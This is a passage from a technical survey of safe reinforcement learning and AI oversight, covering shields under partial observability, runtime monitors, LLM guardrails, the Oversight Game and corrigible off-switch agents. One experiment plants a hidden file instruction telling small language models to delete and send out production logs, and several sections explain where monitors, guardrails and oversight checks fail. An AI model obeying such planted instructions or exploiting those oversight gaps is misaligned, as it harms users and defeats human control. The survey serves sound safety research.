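Whether a perfectly safe policy exists depends only on the belief's support, the set of states to which the belief gives any weight. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) relies on this fact. A policy that is certain to be safe under one belief must be safe from every state in its support, so it is also safe under any other belief with the same support. The designer can therefore treat the supports as the states of an ordinary finite MDP and compute its viability kernel by the usual elimination. The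 shield then permits an action only if every support that might follow, whatever the agent observes, is in the kernel.

Carr, Junges and colleagues prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) that an agent using such a shield never enters an unsafe state. As with a classical shield, the designer needs a complete list of possible transitions but not their exact probabilities.

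The same reasoning applies to sensors. Suppose a wear alarm never misses a worn server but goes off by mistake 5% of the time. If the alarm is silent, the server must be in Working, so the agent has to service it after only about 6% of work steps. If the alarm could miss wear, however rarely, silence would no longer rule out wear, and the shield would again require servicing after every work step.

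Knowing the possible states is not enough to keep a learning agent safe. Carr and colleagues gave some agents the belief support as an extra input but no shield, and they still made unsafe choices. An agent may know there could be a gas leak but not have learned that switching on a light would then be dangerous. The shielded agents were safe throughout training and often learned faster. Carr and colleagues also required the shield to keep agents out of dead ends, from which they could no longer be sure of reaching their goal. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action then reaches the goal with probability 1, though there is no limit on how long this takes.

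The main drawback is that the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. Fifty states have about $10^{15}$ possible supports. *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) shows that solving safety games with imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) reports the same complexity for almost-sure safety in POMDPs and proves that a safe policy may need exponential memory.

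Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to search for simple policies that are safe when started from some supports, which avoids building the full MDP of supports. They add these supports to a growing safe region that later policies can aim for. This worked on models with billions of supports. If the region is smaller than the whole kernel, the shield is still safe but blocks some harmless actions.

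### Why limiting risk is harder than excluding it

A designer may accept some risk in order to service the server less often. If the lifetime risk is limited to 1%, the agent can work twice between services at most ten times, because each time adds about 0.1%. That calculation is easy, but no algorithm can answer such questions for every POMDP.

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. It extends this result to infinite-horizon POMDPs, including those in which the aim is to avoid certain states. *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, 2009) proves undecidability specifically for staying in safe states, for every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

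Chatterjee's proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. The player has a set of dominoes, each with one string of digits on the top and another on the bottom, and can use each domino any number of times. The player must decide whether some sequence of dominoes gives the same string along the top as along the bottom.

In the corresponding safety problem, each action chooses a domino. The agent gets no useful observations, so it must commit to a sequence in advance. The transition probabilities encode each row as a number (in decimal, 123 would become 0.321), which determines how likely the agent is to be in a particular hidden state. Chatterjee combines the two rows so that the probability of staying safe is 1/8, minus a penalty if the numbers differ, plus a bonus too small to make up for any difference. This probability exceeds 1/8 only if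 the rows match, so an algorithm that could always tell whether some policy achieves more than 1/8 would solve the puzzle.

Perfect safety is decidable because it depends only on belief supports, the sets of states the agent might be in, and there are finitely many of them. In *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, Rintanen explains how perfect safety differs from average cost by looking at individual runs. A plan is perfectly safe if every run is safe, and each run can be checked separately. Calculating an average cost requires weighing infinitely many runs against each other. The same is true of calculating a probability of failure.

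Chatterjee also proves that if an agent without observations can bring its lifetime risk below a certain threshold, it can bring it to exactly zero. The threshold is $\eta^{2^\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of possible states and $\eta$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. For three states and a smallest probability of 1%, this is $10^{-16}$. Any violation that could happen in the first $2^\ell$ steps would have at least the threshold probability, so a plan with lower risk allows none in those steps. The belief support must also repeat within those steps, because there are only $2^\ell$ sets of states. The agent can then stay safe by repeating the actions between the two occurrences forever.

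However, belief supports can give the wrong answer when some risk is unavoidable. In the earlier example, half the servers had a sturdy disk that the fast action never harmed, and nobody could tell which. In the MDP of supports, the agent stays in the set {sturdy, fragile}, and each fast action might lead to failure. An agent that always takes the fast action therefore seems certain to fail eventually, although half the servers never fail. Chatterjee and colleagues give a four-state example of the same error.

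A designer can still certify a particular policy despite undecidability. If the policy has finite memory, its risk in a known finite POMDP is the failure probability of an ordinary Markov chain, which the designer can calculate. The designer can also compute the best chance any policy can have of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, though this is often slow.

### Combining local shields

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by splitting the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each part also includes the states just outside it that the agent could enter in one step, modeled as exits where nothing further happens. Each part has a local shield that tracks the possible states there, and the agent may take only actions that all the local shields permit. For instance,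 if the agent might be in either of two quadrants, both quadrants' shields must permit the action.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shield never permits an action that could lead to an unsafe state, under these conditions:

- Every state belongs to at least one part, and each part allows for all the real starting states inside it.
- The local shields use the same history of actions and observations, and their sets of possible states together match the set for the whole model.
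- Each part includes every transition that can happen from its states and marks every unsafe state, including any among its exits.

The proof is by induction. Suppose none of the states the agent might be in is unsafe. Every possible next state appears in the part that contains its predecessor, so if it is unsafe, that part's shield blocks any action that could lead to it.

This doesn't prove that some action is always permitted. In the server example, both actions in the Hot state might destroy the server. If Working and Hot are in different parts, the first shield treats Hot as a harmless exit and permits the fast action, and the second shield then has no action to permit. For tasks with a goal, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu therefore direct each part towards a neighbour from which the agent can reach the goal, and compute the neighbour's shield for a generous set of entry states. Without a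 check that the neighbour can take over safely, the guarantee holds only if the agent can stop when no action is permitted.

Computing local shields instead of a single shield saves little or no time for small models. But for a task with 49,235 states, in which the agent had to intercept a robot, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the local shields took about 77 minutes.

Combining shields is harder when several agents act at once and see different things. Suppose two robots can each go through a narrow door or wait, and they crash only if both go. If each robot's shield permits going whenever the other might wait, both may go. The safe solution is to let only one robot choose and make the other wait. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes earlier work that uses a logic solver to decide whether each agent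 can have its own list of permitted actions, such that a central shield would permit every combination of actions from the lists.

### When a neural network estimates the state

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues study an aeroplane that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. To track its belief support, a designer would have to model which images the camera can produce at each position, which may be infeasible. The aeroplane may also be bound to leave the taxiway eventually, in which case no shield can guarantee safety. Scarbro and colleagues therefore accept some risk over a limited number of steps.

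The shield uses conformal prediction to turn the network's single estimate into a set of possible states. In a simple version, the designer takes calibration images, which have known positions and were not used to train the network, and records the probability the network gives to each true position. The designer then picks a cutoff that about 95% of these probabilities exceed. For a new image, the set contains every position whose probability is above the cutoff. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true position at least 95% of the time. The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set.

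To decide what is permitted in a known state, the shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It permits an action if the agent could afterwards keep the risk of entering an unsafe state in that time to at most $\lambda$. For an agent that always knows its state, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

The bound follows from the rule for adding up small risks. A permitted action has at most a $\lambda$ chance of entering an unsafe state immediately, so the agent stays safe at each step with probability at least $1-\lambda$. The number of steps the shield looks ahead doesn't affect the bound. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the chance of entering an unsafe state is at most 10% over one step and at most 96% over 30.

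The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and never reaches one where no action meets the limit. The agent can reach such a state even if the shield looks ahead. Suppose the fast action moves the server from Working to Hot 10% of the time, and the careful action destroys a hot server 1% of the time. The lowest attainable risk after a fast action is 0.1%, so a shield with $\lambda = 0.5\%$ permits it. But in Hot, even the careful action's 1% risk exceeds the limit. If the agent has to act anyway, the bound no longer holds.

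The theorem also does not cover agents that estimate their state with a neural network. For these, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee, that each permitted action meets the risk limit with probability at least 95% if perception is perfect from then on. They have not yet established even this, because the shield changes where the aeroplane goes and so which images it sees, and calibration images from an aeroplane steering at random may not be representative. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly with images from the shielded system, but leave this and a guarantee for whole runs to future work. The chance of at least one error also grows over a run. If each set independently had a 5% chance of missing the true position, the chance that at least one of 30 sets would miss it is 79%.

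They tested the method with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aeroplane and divided its position and heading into 15 states. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to fail but more likely to get stuck, because larger sets of possible states left fewer actions that were safe in all of them. Some of the reduction in failures came from runs that ended early because the robot got stuck. At 95% coverage, the robot completed more runs than one whose shield used only the network's single best estimate.

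### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A language-model agent's transcript is fully visible but too long and varied to serve as a state, so *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, by Baheri and Wei, reduces it to predicates, the short list of yes/no facts mentioned earlier. Their file-system sandbox has four predicates, which give 16 combinations: whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. The agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt.

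Baheri and Wei estimate the transition probabilities from logs and put a margin of error around each estimate. If the logs contain too few examples of an action in some state, the method assumes the worst outcome that the designer has listed as possible. It then calculates the highest risk that any agent could cause within a fixed number of steps using only permitted actions. This limit on risk is a certificate that holds with 95% confidence for every agent behind the shield, so a company can replace the language model without recalculating the certificate.

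The certificate depends on the Markov assumption that, once the predicates and the action are known, the rest of the transcript has no effect on what happens next. The agent may still use the whole transcript to choose its action.

If the predicates omit a relevant fact, the certificate can be wrong even when its stated confidence is high. Suppose writing to the production system is harmless with confirmation and always harmful without it, but the predicates don't record confirmation. If the agent in the logs always asked first, the data contain thousands of harmless writes. The method then certifies a low risk for writing, and more logs of this kind only lower the certified risk. A new agent that doesn't ask causes harm with every write. A designer who knows that confirmation matters but can't observe it should treat it like hidden wear and assume it may be missing.

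Baheri and Wei also calculate how much a small departure from the assumption could raise the risk. If the rest of the transcript can change the next-state probabilities by at most $\eta$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, then the risk over $T$ steps rises by at most $T\eta/2$. Over 10 steps, that limit is 5 percentage points for $\eta = 0.01$ and 100 for $\eta = 0.2$, which makes the certificate worthless. To detect departures, they tested whether the next state also depended on the previous one. With all four predicates, they found no dependence in any of the 15 cases with enough data. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, they found dependence in 4 of 7. The test can show that a predicate is missing, but passing it doesn't prove that the list is complete, since it covers only situations in the logs and looks only one step back.

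A shield that meets the risk limit always exists, because one that permits only halting has a certified risk of zero. Baheri and Wei call this shield "safe and useless", since the agent never does any work. Their algorithm starts by permitting everything and removes one action at a time, preferring removals that reduce risk most while leaving the task possible. If nothing else meets the limit, it ends with the shield that always halts. Even that shield is safe only if halting is safe, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable.

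Baheri and Wei used a small grid with known probabilities, so they could compare the certified risk with the true risk. One shield had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. In two sets of 100 trials with fresh logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

In the sandbox, they built shields from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero and blocked nothing, so an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The robust shield blocked 4.2% of state-action pairs, and the adversarial agent caused no harm.

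Baheri and Wei then put language models behind a shield built from the scripted agent's logs. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but a fourth block in a row ended the run.

| Agent (models at temperature 0) | Unsafe runs: no shield | Unsafe runs: shield | Task success: no shield | Task success: shield |
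|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3B model did better with the shield because it tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked the change, the model went back and asked. The 1.5B model began every run with the same forbidden call and always halted.

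The seven agents tested, which included the same models at a higher temperature, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 shielded runs. But these are small, older models. A more capable agent might find a way to cause harm that the predicates don't record, such as the scheduled script described earlier, and the certificate would not cover it.

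## Monitoring and human intervention

Unlike a shield, a monitor might only watch the agent and report violations. It prevents a violation only if a person or program can act on the report in time. Computer security researchers developed much of the theory of monitoring to run untrusted programs safely.

### What a monitor can report

An agent that breaks the rule "never enter an unsafe state" does so at a particular step, so a finite record of the run is enough to prove the violation. Theorists call such rules *safety properties*. By contrast, no finite record can prove that an agent has broken the rule "eventually back up the database", because the backup might still come.

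*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes the usual kind of monitor, which has three verdicts: satisfied, violated and inconclusive. The monitor reports a violation once every possible continuation of the recorded events would break the rule. For the rule "never enter Failed", the verdict stays inconclusive while the server runs and changes to violated when it fails. The verdict never changes to satisfied, because the server could always fail at the next step. A monitor with a model of the server could sometimes report a violation earlier, when failure had become unavoidable, but that would also be too late to prevent it.

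In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider characterised the rules that a monitor can enforce if it sees each action before it happens and can either accept it or halt the program. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, restate his result as showing that such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties. This suggests that a monitor can keep an agent out of unsafe states if it can block every action, as the result assumes.

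### Which events the monitor controls

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes three uses of a monitor. In runtime verification, the monitor only reports. In runtime adaptation, it reacts to a violation, for example by changing the system to prevent the same error from recurring. In runtime enforcement, it acts before the violation, by blocking actions or adding its own. An enforcing monitor should be *sound*, so that the rule always holds, and *transparent*, so that compliant behaviour is left essentially unchanged. These requirements resemble the safety and permissiveness of a shield.

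Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé extend this to four kinds:

| Kind of event | Monitor can block it | Monitor can add it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request |
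| Observable | No | No | The server failing |

If every event is merely observable, Khoury and Hallé prove that the only enforceable rule is one that no run could break anyway.

The server is a mixed case if the monitor can block the fast action but not the failure that may follow it. The monitor then can't enforce "never enter Failed" without changing some compliant runs. Most fast actions do no harm, so blocking one may change a run that would have complied, but once the server is failing, the monitor can't stop it. The monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, "never take the fast action". Khoury and Hallé show that this is the general solution for a monitor that can block some events and only observe the rest. If the monitor is also allowed to remove actions from compliant runs, it can enforce a rule exactly when there is a stricter rule it can enforce by blocking. A classical shield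 enforces the least strict rule of this kind.

Other monitors hold actions back and release them once the whole sequence complies. For example, a monitor could hold a deletion until a backup has finished. This doesn't work if the agent needs an outside response to the held action before it can continue, such as a reply to an email.

Control over the agent's actions is also useless in a state with no safe action, such as Hot without the cooling action.

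### Enough time to respond

A monitor that alerts when the server enters Failed prevents nothing, because Failed is permanent. Suppose the monitor instead alerts $k$ steps after the server enters Hot, and a response takes another $r$ steps. The response is to use the cooling action, which always returns the server to Working. If a hot server fails after $D$ steps without cooling, the monitor prevents the failure only if

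$$D > k + r.$$

With $D = 10$ and $k = 2$, a response within 5 steps is in time, but one that takes 8 steps is not.

If the time to failure is random, a delayed intervention usually can't guarantee safety. In the earlier example, each fast action had a 10% chance of destroying a hot server. If the agent takes that action for 5 steps before cooling starts, the server has a $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%, chance of failing during the delay. If the agent instead takes the careful action, which has a 1% risk per step, the chance is about 5%.

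A response can also be too late even if it comes before the failure. The car in the section on barrier functions is driving at 20 metres per second towards a cliff 100 metres away, and its stopping distance is 40 metres. It would reach the edge in 5 seconds, but someone has to brake within 3. In general, the deadline is the moment the system leaves the viability kernel, which may be long before it fails.

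A designer can remove the deadline by making the agent wait for approval *before* a risky action, as long as waiting is safe. The server agent can wait indefinitely in Working while taking the careful action, but it can't wait indefinitely in Hot.

Missed warnings also add up over a long run. If an agent heads for an unsafe state on one occasion in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses 1% of these cases, the agent is almost certain to enter an unsafe state within a million occasions.

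### When correction afterwards is enough

Khoury and Hallé also consider a monitor that can't block or delay anything but can add actions afterwards. It can enforce any rule that it can always satisfy again by adding a finite number of actions, whatever has happened so far. For example, it can enforce "restart the server after every failure" if a restart always works, but it can't enforce "never fail".

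Such a monitor can also enforce some prohibitions, if it acts before the agent can break them. In Khoury and Hallé's example, the monitor enforces a rule against doing the same thing twice in a row by adding a different action after each occurrence. A monitor could similarly protect the server that wears out invisibly by adding a service action after every work action, provided it always does so before the agent's next step.

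If harm is fully reversible, correcting it may be better than preventing it. Suppose an operator can restore a failed server in 5 steps and nobody suffers from the outage. With $p = 0.01$, an agent that always takes the fast action earns an average of about 1.9 per step, compared with 1 for the careful agent. But if the agent deletes the only copy of the customers' backups, no later action can restore them.

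Correction can also suffice if the designer can tolerate a limited number of violations. A monitor can count them and have the agent stopped before it exceeds the limit. "Never send more than ten harmful messages" is itself a safety property, so the monitor has to act in time to prevent the eleventh. If an agent sends one message per second, 1% of its messages are harmful and a person takes ten minutes to stop it, about six more harmful messages go out after the alert. The alert would have to come after the third or fourth harmful message, and even then the agent might exceed the limit by chance.

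### Guardrails on language models

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) reviews the guardrails that developers put around language models. Moderation systems such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard sort prompts and outputs into categories of harm and block or flag them. In the terms used above, blocking an output before anyone receives it is enforcement, while flagging it is only detection. Other frameworks let a developer combine several checks.

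Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that existing guardrails mainly reduce risk in practice and don't provide enforceable guarantees. One reason is that many of the checks are trained models, which make mistakes and cover a fixed list of harms. Another is that the checks mostly judge one input or output at a time. A conversation can go wrong gradually even if every message looks acceptable, much as the shield that looked only one step ahead let the server enter Hot.

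In the Grounded Observer system, a second model checks each candidate response against a set of rules, taking into account the interaction so far. It can filter the response, request a new one or redirect the conversation. Its developers used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. It offers no absolute guarantee, because the observer has to estimate the state of the conversation and nobody can turn social norms into exact rules.

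### The Oversight Game

People can't check everything a fast agent does, so a designer has to decide when they should look. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a human. A trained policy, which stays fixed, proposes an action at each step. The agent chooses whether to *play*, which carries out the proposal, or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. In every other case the proposal goes ahead. In particular, the human can't stop an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent asking when it should. (An agent that asks a mentor for help while it learns faces a similar choice.)

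Their first theorem shows that if an agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the human doesn't lose. The theorem assumes that when either player changes policy, that player's gain equals the change in one shared quantity, called the potential. It also assumes that being asked more often has no separate benefit for the human. The result follows because the agent's gain is the change in the potential, and the human's gain is the same change plus a term that can't be negative under the second assumption.

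The theorem protects the human's total value but doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids unsafe states. Suppose both players share one reward, asking a question reduces the shared reward by 0.1, and playing has a 0.1% chance of causing a harm that reduces it by 50. The expected loss from playing is 0.05, so both players gain when the agent stops asking, even though it can then enter the unsafe state. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the players' rewards differ. If each player's reward has a private component of up to 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the human may lose up to 40.

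The second theorem is about safety itself. Both players receive the same reward, which subtracts $\lambda$ for each unsafe action, $c_{\text{ask}}$ for each question and $c_{\text{over}}$ for each step of oversight. Overman and Bayati prove that if at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, the safe pair with the smallest deduction for questions and oversight is an equilibrium within the set of safe pairs. Neither player can reduce that deduction alone without giving up safety. This follows almost directly from the definition, because safe pairs differ only in that deduction. The main difficulty is the assumption that a safe pair exists, since the human must always have a safe action to substitute, which is impossible outside the viability kernel.

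To make the players avoid unsafe pairs as well, the penalty has to be large enough. Overman and Bayati assume that every unsafe pair of policies causes a violation with probability at least $\eta$, and give the condition

$$\lambda > \frac{c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}.$$

With both costs at 0.1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the penalty must exceed 2,000. The assumption that such an $\eta$ exists is reasonable for a finite model in which each player always makes the same choice in the same state. But if the players may choose at random, there is usually no such $\eta$, because an agent can skip a necessary question with arbitrarily small probability.

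The proof also has a gap, because it does not discount the penalty for later violations. Suppose one check now, at a cost of 0.2, would prevent an otherwise certain violation 1,000 steps later, after which the run ends. Here $\eta = 1$, so the formula requires a penalty of only 20. But even a penalty of 2,000 is worth less than 0.09 after discounting, so the optimal pair skips the check. The designer can repair the condition by defining $\eta$ as a *discounted* probability of violation, as in the earlier bound for penalties.

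Overman and Bayati tested the game in a grid world where lava blocked the agent's usual route in three places. The overseer had no information about the goal and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, and by the end the players intervened on 28% of steps. Each measurement used 50 runs, so a result of zero is compatible with a true risk of up to about 6%.

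They also built 144 scenarios in which a language model uses tools. In one, a user asks the agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email to a party that starts at 8 pm. The agent might admit the wrong people or never end the guests' access. Never checking has an expected reward of −32, checking every step −18, and checking only the two risky decisions about +21. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model learned the roles of agent and human overseer. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent asked at about 99% of risky decisions and the overseer checked at 99.8%, while both rates were below 4% at safe steps. The descriptions of risky steps often pointed out the problem, for example that the user had given no end time, which made those steps easier to recognise.

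If the two models' mistakes were independent, about 1% of risky decisions would still go unchecked, which is too many for a long-running agent.

### Agents that defer to an off-switch

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Nayebi, tries to make deference the agent's own highest priority. In each round the agent can act immediately, shut itself down, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the agent off. Its five objectives, in order of priority, are to defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do the task. The agent fails if it acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or takes a high-impact step.

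If the agent optimises these objectives perfectly and their weights are far enough apart, it never fails, however many rounds it runs. For a trained agent with small errors, Nayebi's multi-step theorem bounds the probability of a failure within $T$ rounds:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\, C\,\big(1+\gamma^{-1}+\gamma^{-2}+\dots+\gamma^{-(T-1)}\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ combines the errors in the learned objectives and in planning, and $C$ is smaller when the weights are further apart. To prove the bound, suppose the agent waited in round $t$ instead of failing. Its discounted reward would rise by at least $\gamma^t$ times the probability of that failure, times a safety margin. Since the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, this probability is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^t$ divided by the margin. Summing over all rounds and types of failure gives the bound.

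The bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds, again because a late failure reduces the discounted reward very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum in brackets is about 2.3 million after 1,000 rounds and about 53 billion after 2,000. If $C = 1$, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 4 in a billion to keep the probability of failure under 1% over 1,000 rounds.

A discount factor of 0.99 is also outside the range for which Nayebi shows that suitable weights exist. The gain from correcting one round has to outweigh the greatest possible loss in all later rounds, and at 0.99 that loss can be 99 times the full range of one round's reward. Suitable weights exist only for discount factors below 1/3 at best. For higher factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping them all to a narrower range shrinks the gain as well as the loss. Even at a discount factor of 0.3, where suitable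 weights can exist, the sum reaches about 73,000 after 10 rounds.

A second part of the theorem concerns a gradual loss of control, which a meter $L$ measures from 0 to 1. Provided the agent never fails, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most

$$e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}.$$

For 1,000 rounds and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 0.9995, and for any lower level it is even closer to 1. It therefore allows for losing control almost every time, and it gets weaker the longer the agent runs. A better bound, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds, may be possible. Ville's inequality, a standard result, would give one if the meter could never fall below zero and its expected value never rose. Starting from 0.01, the meter would then have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1.

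Even if an agent deferred perfectly, the outcome would still depend on the human's decisions. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves every request. The agent waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves its off switch alone, then carries out a harmful action with permission. To prove that the agent benefits people on balance, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches it off whenever the available evidence favours doing so.

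## Learning to avoid unsafe states in an unknown environment

A classical shield needs a complete list of possible transitions. Without one, the agent has to learn which actions are dangerous, either from experience or from someone who already knows. Learning from experience is safest in a simulator, where the agent can fail and start again. Even there, no fixed amount of training is enough for an agent to learn to stay safe permanently in every environment.

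### Training with restarts

Suppose an agent controls a server with two settings. At each step, one setting has a probability $p$ of permanently repairing a hidden fault, and the other has the same probability of destroying the server. Otherwise nothing visible happens. The agent doesn't know which setting is which. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses an example with this structure.

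If the agent has seen neither a repair nor a failure after $N$ trials, it can only guess. It is in this position with probability at least $(1-p)^N$, and any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible worlds. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below $\delta$ in both worlds, the agent therefore needs $(1-p)^N/2 \le \delta$, or

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

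For $\delta = 10\%$, this is about 1,600 trials if $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. No fixed number of trials is enough for every $p$. The bound holds even if the agent can restart at will and try any action in any state.

Yang and colleagues prove a general version for goals in linear temporal logic. They call a goal learnable if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every finite MDP, using a number of samples that depends on the size of the MDP and the required accuracy but not on the transition probabilities. A goal is learnable exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has achieved it. "Never enter an unsafe state" therefore isn't learnable, although "stay safe for 100 steps" is.

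Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for safety at about the same time. In their setting, the algorithm proposes a new policy after every sample, and a successful algorithm may propose only a limited number of bad ones. Suppose an agent can stay on its current server or move permanently to a backup. In one environment, the current server never fails and the backup fails with probability 0.00005 per step. In another, these probabilities are swapped. Suppose also that some algorithm proposes at most 1,000 bad policies with probability 90% in every environment.

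In either world, the first 2,001 samples contain no failure with probability at least 90%. So with probability at least 80%, no failure occurs and most of the algorithm's first 2,001 policies are good. Without a failure, the two worlds look identical. If the same algorithm ran where neither server ever failed, most of its policies would therefore have to be good for the first world with probability at least 80%, and good for the second with probability at least 80%. No policy is good for both worlds, so these two events cannot happen together, and their probabilities cannot add up to 160%.

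A finite horizon removes the difficulty because very rare transitions then hardly matter. If only the next 1,000 steps count and the designer accepts a 1% risk, even the wrong setting is good enough when $p$ is below one in 100,000. When $p$ is higher than that, about 230,000 trials give the agent at least a 90% chance of seeing a repair or a failure and so learning which setting is which.

Prior knowledge can also help. If the designer knows a minimum for every non-zero transition probability, a fixed number of trials is enough to reach a chosen level of confidence, as with robust shields. Without such a minimum, the designer may have to rely on algorithms, like the one by Palasamudram and colleagues, that eventually find the best policy but provide no way to detect when they have. Yang and colleagues tested several existing algorithms, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as the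 critical probability fell.

### Exploring without restarts

A deployed agent may get only one attempt. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens if such an agent must eventually behave optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, a class much broader than finite MDPs. They require the gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable to shrink to zero with probability 1. This standard is modest because it ignores past mistakes. An agent that has destroyed its server meets it if its actions can no longer affect its value.

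Yet the standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an agent that meets it, any given event, such as the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$.

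The theorem needs one assumption, called "No Heaven", about the true environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's value must not approach 1, as it would if the agent could count on nearly maximal rewards forever.

For the proof, suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions $n$ times and then never again, although the situation for trying it keeps recurring. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the agent tries the sequence once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never receives this reward. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below the maximum, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never closes in the second environment. This contradicts the requirement that the agent become optimal in every environment. The agent must therefore try every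 sequence infinitely often. If each attempt at some sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the agent is eventually destroyed with probability 1.

An agent of this kind would keep taking the fast action while the server was working. It could do so less and less often, but the sum of the risks would still be infinite.

The theorem still holds if a shield prevents the harm by removing the fast action, because destroying the server then becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when its destruction becomes inaccessible, because for an advanced agent in the real world this would mean a large loss of ability. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself.

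A designer can also drop the requirement that the agent eventually act optimally. An agent that maximises expected reward according to its beliefs may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In one of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing before an unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops. It may miss a large reward, but it doesn't keep taking risks forever. Whether such an agent stops before entering an unsafe state depends on its initial beliefs.

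### Learning from a mentor

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by asking someone who knows what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent with a *mentor*. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as the load on a server, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor would take. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which need not be the best one.

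The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of action $y_t$ is one minus the per-step risk of catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which this probability falls short of the mentor's on the same inputs:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice it could see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

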